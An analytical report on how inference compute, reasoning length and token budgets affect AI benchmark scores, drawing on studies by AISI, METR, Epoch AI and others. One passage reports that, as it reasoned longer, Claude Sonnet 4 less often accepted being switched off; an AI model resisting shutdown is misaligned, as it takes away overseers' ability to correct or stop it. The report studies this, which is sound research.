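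Both panels of OpenAI's o1 chart appear to cover a factor of about 100 in compute, which allows a rough comparison between inference and reinforcement learning. Over that range, more inference raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, and at that rate it would take 10,000 times as much of it to go from 20% to 80%. Inference may still cost more overall, because its cost recurs with every task. The first reasoning models also used so little reinforcement learning that multiplying it by ten barely changed the total cost of training.

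Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), separated the effect of training from the effect of longer reasoning for one reasoning model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. He compared it with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he took to be the model it started from. He measured how much better the reasoning model did when both models wrote the same number of tokens, and attributed that difference to training. The rest of the gain appeared only when the reasoning model wrote more, up to 30 times as much. The table gives both parts in percentage points. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, and the mock AIME is a practice version of the AIME exam.

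| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated that training and longer reasoning each accounted for about half of the improvement. They measured the effect of training by switching the reasoning mode off, but Ord points out that the model still wrote about twice as much as its predecessor with the mode off, so their estimate for training included some of the effect of length. Ord's own figures depend on a guess about which model Sonnet 3.7 started from, and they assume a straight trend line, although the real trend must bend near 0% and 100%. When he used a curved line instead, training still accounted for the smaller share. All the data come from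 one company's models.

The older Sonnet would probably not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use such long chains. Ord's figures show how much of the improvement the newer model would lose if its reasoning were cut back to the old length. Capping its output would remove most of the gain, and lifting the cap would restore it without further training.

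Training a model to reason at length can take very little compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. This took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, or about seven processor-hours, and raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50%. That figure excludes the compute used to develop the stronger Gemini model. But for someone who has a model's parameters and can get such examples, a lack of training in long reasoning is not much of an obstacle.

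### Setting the length from outside

Muennighoff and colleagues also found a simple way to control how long their model reasoned. Their software shortens the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, which makes the model answer from its reasoning so far. It lengthens the reasoning by blocking that marker and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop, but after the added "Wait" it reread the word and counted three.

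Forcing the model to reason longer by adding "Wait" raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems on a 30-problem exam. The gains leveled off by about the sixth "Wait", and adding too many could send the model into repetitive loops. Muennighoff and colleagues also argue that long reasoning works better than voting, because voting over up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match their model's score. However, the original model had not been trained on the 1,000 examples, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of serial reasoning.

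Commercial models now offer a choice of effort levels. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the model receives the level as part of the request and has learned during training how thorough to be at each one. According to Anthropic's documentation, the setting affects every token the model writes, including its tool calls and final reply. The effort level therefore influences how much a model writes but does not cap it. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max, and a separate output limit of 128,000 tokens.

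In September 2026, Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of the model's effort levels on its Intelligence Index, which combines a range of benchmarks. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's total output on the index grew elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66. That is a little under eight points for each tenfold increase in output, far less than the 30 points on o1's AIME chart, though the two scales are not directly comparable. Going from the second-highest level (xhigh) to the highest (max) added one point and raised the cost per task by 38%, from $2.72 to $3.76.

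How large the gain from longer reasoning appears depends on the measure. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional work that ranks models by Elo rating, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5 scored 407 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, using about eight times as many output tokens. By the standard Elo formula, the high-effort work would win about 91% of direct comparisons with the low-effort work.

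The highest effort setting does not always give the best result. On another version of the Intelligence Index, where scores are lower, Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at 43 for medium effort, 47 for high, 50 for xhigh and 49 for max. The one-point drop from xhigh to max could be noise, but a tester who ran only max would have missed the best score.

A limit on effort also has to change with the model. On version 4.2 of the index, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 at medium effort for $1.16 a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51 at maximum effort for $1.25. Anthropic advises users that a leading model at low or medium effort often outperforms an older one at high or maximum effort.

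### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A model that keeps reasoning after it has found the right answer can switch to a wrong one. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When More Thinking Hurts* with two open models of 32 billion parameters, s1-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They used the "Wait" method to hold each model to budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens on 60 AIME problems. The R1 model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 46.5% with 4,000 and 55.8% with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% with 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, its accuracy peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000.

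The levelling off is clear, but the evidence for a decline is weak. On 60 problems, 0.9 points is about half a problem, and the drop on GPQA Diamond is about five questions out of 198. The best token budget also depended on problem difficulty. On MATH-500, the easiest problems needed about 1,000 tokens, while the hardest benefited from up to 7,500.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which the R1 model changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In one counting problem, it reached the correct answer of 220 within 4,000 tokens, then concluded that it had double-counted and changed the answer to 198. In 16 cases it tried a second method and made a mistake, and in the other ten its reasoning became repetitive or unfocused. Their totals for changed answers are harder to trust. From 12,000 tokens onwards they list 79 changes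 from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers, but accuracy on the 60 problems hardly changed.

Much larger declines appear on tasks designed to cause them. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine models trivial counting questions with distracting material. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, followed by several irrelevant statements about probability and the question of how many fruits there are. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distractions were code. OpenAI's o3 was much less affected, and in one version of the code task it improved with more reasoning.

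Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. When Opus 4 had no examples and answered immediately, it relied mostly on hours of study, which had by far the strongest link to grades. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

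Longer reasoning sometimes changed the models' stated preferences too. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 how it felt about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% as the model reasoned longer. For o3, that share rose from 72% to 76%. Answers to most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

Some of the apparent harm from longer reasoning is due to question difficulty, because harder questions tend to draw longer answers. When Zhou and colleagues let the R1 model decide when to stop on AIME and MATH-500 problems, 71.9% of its answers under 4,000 tokens were right, but only 44.7% of those over 12,000. They take this as support for their results with forced lengths, but the long answers came mainly from harder problems, so their accuracy would have been lower even if length did no harm.

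Gema and colleagues removed this difference by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length. The longest answers were still less accurate. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. This does not prove that longer reasoning caused the errors, because an attempt that goes wrong early may run longer as a result. A better test is to ask the models for different amounts of reasoning. When the researchers did this, the decline disappeared for R1 but remained for Opus 4. Asking for more reasoning therefore makes some models less accurate on some tasks, but the largest drop in the study seems to have occurred because R1's wrong attempts tended to run longer.

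## What do agents gain from budgets of millions of tokens?

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, chooses an action such as running a command, receives the result and starts again. Each pass through the loop is a turn, and one continuous attempt at a task, with all its reasoning and tool use, is a trajectory. The model processes the accumulated text again on every turn, so an agent whose history averages 50,000 tokens over 200 turns processes 10 million tokens, even if it writes only a small part of them.

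Agent budgets usually count input as well as output tokens, and the average price per token is low. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark in which models rewrite working programs in another language, the top-ranked model used about 352 million tokens and cost $76 per test. That is 22 cents per million tokens, whereas Kimi K3's output tokens cost $15 per million at launch.

### A controlled test of larger budgets

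The most systematic evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models. The study covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 and seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, three successive versions each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted five of the benchmarks in the same scaffold. Data for the other two benchmarks, which test hacking, came from earlier AISI runs. One is a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network.

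The researchers let agents work longer in three ways. They allowed each trajectory 5 to 30 million tokens in the main experiment and up to 100 million in the hacking tests. When an agent's history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier turns (context compaction). In the main experiment, agents could also submit up to 999 answers per trajectory, but the run ended early if a separate model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

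Each of the six models made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether each answer was right, and the run stopped at the first right answer. The table compares the results with those at the budgets that published evaluations typically allow. The last column, calculated from the others, divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

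| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
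| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 software engineering tasks | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 100 medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For each tenfold increase in budget, scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as much as scores on FrontierMath. The total gain on TerminalBench was almost as negligible as the one on SWE-Bench Pro, but its budget rose by only 37%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, because each of the 12 problems is worth more than eight points and the gain varied widely between models.

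AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 analysis, reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks as the budget rose from 1 million tokens to 10 million. This seems to conflict with the results above, but McFadyen and colleagues started from the most generous published limits, 7.3 and 16 million tokens, by which point most of the improvement had already happened. AISI doesn't specify whether the 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The models ended up solving about two-thirds of the tasks, so at 1 million tokens they would have solved a little over 40% if it means percentage points, or a little over 50% if the increase is relative.

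Some published tests stop agents too early to show the gains from budgets of millions of tokens. The strictest limit on SWE-Bench Pro corresponds to about 473,000 tokens. Readers often can't tell whether a test stopped too early, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

### Which curves were still rising

The researchers counted a curve as flat if its slope between half the token cap and the full cap was below one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, performance was still rising at the cap for all six models tested on TerminalBench, all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks, and three of the five on The Last Ones. Of the other two on The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested there, seems to have levelled off because it could not get any further, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at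 a high completion rate.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off below 5 million tokens when they got no feedback. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a task gives the agent a productive way to use it. A programming agent can run its code, read the error and fix the bug. An agent answering a medical question without tools can only reread and rephrase what it already knows. They also stress that their plateaus apply to one simple scaffold and that other methods might get further. Researchers disagree about how much plateaus reflect limits set by training.

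### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A higher score can reflect greater reach, reliability or efficiency. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two separate trajectories, which rules out a single lucky success. Reliability is the share of trajectories that succeed on tasks within reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a success takes. If an older model solves a task in two of five attempts, a newer model that solves it in all five is more reliable, and one that needs a quarter of the tokens per success is more efficient. If the newer model also solves a task that the older one never could, it has greater reach.

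Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The newest model was an estimated 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest, released a year earlier, to have a capture-the-flag task of average difficulty within reach. The difference was 25 points on TerminalBench and about 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

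Efficiency gains were less consistent. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter of the oldest model's output tokens, or 40% on only the tasks that every model could solve. It needed about two-thirds as many on TerminalBench, and there was no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. So a token cap chosen for an older model would often restrict a newer one less, even on tasks that both can do.

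### Feedback and the choice of a final answer

Letting agents submit more than one answer raised success rates on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. The gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with this feedback and 13 without it.

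An agent has a reason to try something else if it detects that its answer is wrong. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of unsuccessful trajectories ended with tokens left because the agent kept repeating itself. Some plateaus may therefore occur because the agent stops searching, and a scaffold that kept it searching might raise them. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsuccessful trajectories ran out of tokens, which is consistent with that benchmark's rising curves.

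In ordinary use, an agent gets reliable feedback only when something can supply it, such as a program's tests, a proof checker or the computer system under attack. The study counts a trajectory as a success if any of its answers was right, which is generous in the runs without feedback, because neither the agent nor a user would know which answer to keep. The curves can never fall, because a later mistake does not cancel an earlier success, so they would not show the kind of harm from longer reasoning that Gema and colleagues found.

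When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, the solve rate dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using another model to pick among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

The researchers also compared one long trajectory with ten short ones that split the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the cap, the short trajectories scored 19 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam, but only 6 points higher on TerminalBench and 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget began to help only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens, because each attempt needs a couple of million to make progress. Newer models gained less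 from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with a single long trajectory.

The largest gain from splitting, 28 points, was on HealthBench, but it is doubtful because a small model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the answers. Where two stronger models agreed on a score between 0 and 1, GPT-4o-mini's score was more than 0.2 too high for 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low for 18%. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not when one high score out of ten is enough to count as a success. The same problem limits repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier.

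### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI had already found large effects from larger budgets on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests from March 2026 with the security company Irregular, in which AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released since November 2025 could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budgets, while older models gained less.

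The runs cost $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this cost fell at first as the budget grew and later rose, because much of the extra money went to attempts that were already beyond recovery. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with the small budget and 167 million with the large one. A user who can keep retrying might prefer the small budget for such a task. But some tasks had no successes at all with small budgets, so the budget with the lowest cost per success can be much smaller than the one needed to show everything the model can do.

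To find out why harder tasks take more tokens, AISI's July analysis compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. It covered 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. The tokens required grew as a power of the human time, with considerable variation around the trend. A fixed budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. For example, The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

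AISI then estimated how the budget changes a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. At an 80% success rate on the hacking tasks, the horizon of the leading models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon grows as the budget to some power x, then

14 / 2 = (50 / 2.5)^x, so x = log 7 / log 20 ≈ 0.65.

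On this estimate, a tenfold increase in budget makes the horizon about 4.5 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes nearly three times the budget. The exponent is this report's estimate from AISI's two points; AISI does not give one. AISI rounded both horizons, so the true exponent between these points could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.77. Another recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours over the same range of budgets, which gives an exponent of 0.6.

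AISI reports an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0 for the relationship between human time and required tokens. Its rounded examples are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Between a minute and an hour, human time grows 60-fold, but tokens grow at least 100-fold. The exponent therefore fits the examples better if it describes how human time grows with tokens, rather than how tokens grow with human time. Read that way, it is also close to the estimate of 0.65.

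The effect of the budget is large compared with the effect of new models. AISI had previously estimated, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 would take about 13 months of new models. A larger budget also makes progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. These results cover only narrow hacking tasks in which success is easy to confirm, and predicting results at still larger budgets is a separate problem.

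### Budgets of billions of tokens

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, gives agents much longer tasks. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet, and the new version must match the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. The 25 target programs include compression tools, programming-language interpreters and software for biologists.

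Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Its best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. On one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600. Many other software benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task. But according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, every model failed on the most complex programs even with these budgets. Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%.

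The original programs are open source, so the models may have seen their code during training. Epoch AI checked for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they had partly memorised. Memorisation may have contributed to the successes, but it doesn't explain all of them. The scores also depend on the exact limits. Epoch AI's original study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for all but the largest programs and set no time limit, whereas its leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens but only seven days, which the 19-day run would have exceeded.

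Large budgets have achieved much less on a task with no fixed end point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that human contributors spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement, so $10,000 of human work would achieve about 4%. The agents could measure their results here as well, but small gains were hard to distinguish from noise and the easiest improvements had already been made.

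### Teams of agents

A project can also use many agents at once. Members of a team divide the work, whereas each of the parallel attempts in AISI's study took on the whole task. Each agent has its own limit on how much text it can read at once, so a team can read more of a large project at once than a single agent can.

The time saved by dividing a project among agents depends on how much of the work must be done in sequence. If a share s of the work is sequential and n agents divide the rest perfectly, the project takes s + (1 − s)/n of the original time, by Amdahl's law. With 10% of the work sequential, 16 agents finish about 6.4 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than ten times as fast. The team still processes at least as many tokens as a single agent would, plus the tokens its members use to coordinate. A limit on running time therefore restricts a team much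 less than a limit on total tokens does.

Agents have completed projects that would take people many weeks or months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and a port of a giant game. The results were imperfect, and the tasks were unusually well specified. These projects show what agents can produce with a large total effort, but not how much teamwork contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to give a team and a single agent the same total budget.

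Spending on this scale is already routine at OpenAI. According to the company's *Research acceleration*, its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and its 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost about $137 a day, so $23,000 a day would pay for about 170 agents working around the clock at that rate.

### Time horizons and everyday work

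METR tracks progress across models by estimating their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR updated its chart of these horizons in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). Horizons in the original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the update, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

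A time horizon summarizes performance at a particular budget, so a rising trend can reflect better models, larger budgets or both. AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens shows that the choice of budget can matter a lot. The effect may be smaller on METR's tasks, since AISI noted in March that METR's results suggested large budgets might not keep helping on all software tasks.

The horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

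Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons in everyday work appear to be much shorter. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so they probably succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours. On AISI's hacking tasks, the leading models had an estimated 80% success rate at about 14 hours with the larger budget. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier, and that the gap between the two is growing. The OpenAI and AISI tasks differ in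 many other ways, and nobody has compared them at equal budgets, but the results suggest that a long horizon on checkable tasks is not a good measure of how much an agent can do in general.

### Why the Riemann proof cannot settle the question

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed with several proof checkers that every step was valid, as Understanding AI reports.

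Searching for a proof suits a very large inference budget because Lean can reject any number of failed attempts. But Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that enormous computing power was essential. That is plausible, but no published figure supports it.

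The length of the proof doesn't help much either. Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, so the original length is a poor guide to how much text a proof needs. Neither version includes the failed attempts that came before it.

It is also uncertain which model was used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the point that AI companies have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Alpöge's contribution also matters. In the announcement that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right starting point through a simpler problem, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

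In the notation C(model, budget, scaffold), the proof shows that one combination reached this level with guidance from an expert mathematician. A very strong model with a modest budget could have produced the same result, and so could a somewhat weaker model with a huge budget. To separate the effect of the model from that of the budget, Anthropic could run the same model with smaller budgets and an earlier model with the same budget, giving both the same human guidance. Both models would need to have been trained before the proof became public, because later models may have learned it.

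## Does training still limit what extra inference can buy?

A weaker model given much more inference compute can sometimes match a stronger one, so inference can partly replace training. Researchers describe this tradeoff with an exchange rate, the number of orders of magnitude of extra inference that make up for one order of magnitude less training. At a rate of 1.5, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs about 32 times the inference (10^1.5) to match the original. If the rate were the same at every scale, anyone who could pay for enough inference could reach any capability with a lightly trained model, but training remains a limit if the rate gets worse as inference grows.

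### Exchange rates before reasoning models

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the rate in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a grid of hexagons. Jones trained many AlphaZero-type agents with different amounts of compute. AlphaZero is a successor to the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The agents searched 64 positions per move during training and from 1 to 512 during testing. Ten times more training replaced about 15 times more search, a rate of about 1.2.

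Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended these tests for Epoch AI. They found that a formula of this form fitted the agents' playing strength:

Elo = E + f(log C) + g(log M),

where E is a constant, C is the training compute, M is the number of positions searched, and f and g are S-shaped curves. The exchange rate at any point is the slope of f divided by the slope of g. Once g flattens, its slope is close to zero and the rate becomes enormous, so no practical amount of search can replace more training. Once f flattens, only more search helps. For weak agents, the rate was a little over 1.6. For strong ones, 1.1 orders of magnitude of search made up for 1.6 of training, a rate of about 0.7. Close to perfect play, agents needed both and could not save on either.

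The combinations of training and inference compute that give equal performance form a curve when plotted with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other. In the middle, the curve slopes because more of one makes up for less of the other. Towards the ends, it runs nearly parallel to an axis because extra compute of one kind has stopped helping, so the whole curve is roughly L-shaped. Villalobos and Atkinson counted only the part where the rate of exchange between the two was better than 6 to 1, which in Hex covered up to 1.6 orders of magnitude on each axis.

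They also studied language models, and their estimates depend heavily on the kind of task. The table gives orders of magnitude.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or skills | 1–2 | about 1 |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | 2–3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts | 5–6 | 3–4 |

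The last row is the least certain because it relies on results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system, and on a curve that Villalobos and Atkinson extended over twice the range of the data. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute saved just 1 order of magnitude of training compute. Coverage for Minerva, Google's mathematics model, levelled off even with unlimited submissions. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations of similar techniques to save no more than three or four orders of magnitude of training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives a similar range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it.

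These estimates predate the first reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson could not give a rate for chain of thought because users then either asked for it or didn't, so there were no intermediate amounts to measure. For reinforcement learning, Ord's reading of OpenAI's o1 chart implies a rate of about 0.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

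### An estimate from recent models

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated the rate from published results that include reasoning models. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The scores and output-token counts came from Artificial Analysis, and the estimates of training compute came from Epoch AI. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long documents. The method has four steps:

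1. Group the results by the model's training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide between 10²² and 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. Within each group, sort the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used.
3. Average the ten best scores in each token band and join the averages into a curve.
4. On GPQA Diamond, read off how many tokens each curve needs to reach 70%.

Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP reached 70% with 111,300 tokens. Those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million, which is 14.4 times as many, or 1.16 orders of magnitude more. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson, but that would mean 25 times as many tokens.

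Tokens also overstate the cost for the smaller model, because each of its tokens takes less arithmetic. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of data. A common recipe, known as Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, uses about 20 tokens of data per parameter, so the training compute for N parameters is

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N².

The number of parameters therefore grows with the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters (1/√10), so generating each token takes about a third as much compute. Recent models often depart from this recipe. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it has 5.1 billion active parameters compared with 3.6 billion, so each token takes only about 1.4 times as much compute. The table shows how much more inference the less-trained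 models need in each case, with orders of magnitude in brackets.

| Measured in | Using the token counts | Using the stated 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14 times (1.16) | 25 times (1.4) |
| FLOP, with model sizes from the Chinchilla recipe | 4.5 times (0.66) | 8 times (0.9) |
| FLOP, with the size ratio of the gpt-oss models | 10 times (1.0) | 18 times (1.25) |

Villalobos and Atkinson measured compute, so their results should be compared with the FLOP figures. Based on the token counts given, inference compute replaces training compute at a rate at least as good as the best they expected for ordinary language tasks.

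The rate is still imprecise. Models in two bands whose centres are one order of magnitude apart can differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The models also differ in age and design, and a newer training method could account for part of a gap that the analysis attributes to compute. The token counts appear to be totals for the whole benchmark. If each model answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond once, 111,300 tokens is about 560 per question and 1.6 million is about 8,100. The estimate therefore covers the change from a brief answer to a moderately long chain of thought. It does not show whether the same rate would hold between 1 million and 100 million tokens per task.

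### Two models released on the same day

OpenAI released both gpt-oss models on the same date, so comparing them removes most of the effect of newer methods. Ruiloba Portilla plotted their scores at different reasoning efforts, and the larger model scored higher at every token budget.

On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens, but on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. Each model's rate of gain comes from only two effort settings, and the ratio between the rates can be very large when the smaller model barely improves, so 5.15 is a rough figure.

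The slopes indicate that inference replaces training most effectively on tasks the smaller model can already do fairly well, although Ruiloba Portilla describes the replacement as most effective on hard tasks. If the smaller model gains little from extra tokens on hard problems, more tokens will not help it catch up there. Hard tasks usually matter more for a bound on dangerous capabilities.

### Working for longer than in training

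Training can also limit inference more directly, because a model learns to reason from attempts of a certain length and may be unable to benefit from longer ones. Tillman (2026), in the Forethought essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a system's ability to keep improving with more compute per task than it used in training. Without this ability, a model whose chains of thought never exceeded 100,000 tokens in training gains nothing from extending them to a million.

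Tillman uses the 99th percentile of training compute as the reference point, rather than the longest task in training, because a model learns little from one unusually long example. This percentile is the amount of compute per task, N, such that tasks using N or less account for 99% of all training compute. Suppose a run has ten million tasks of 10¹⁷ FLOP each and a single task of 10²¹. The long task accounts for 0.1% of the total, so N is still 10¹⁷. A thousand such long tasks would account for half of the total and raise N to 10²¹.

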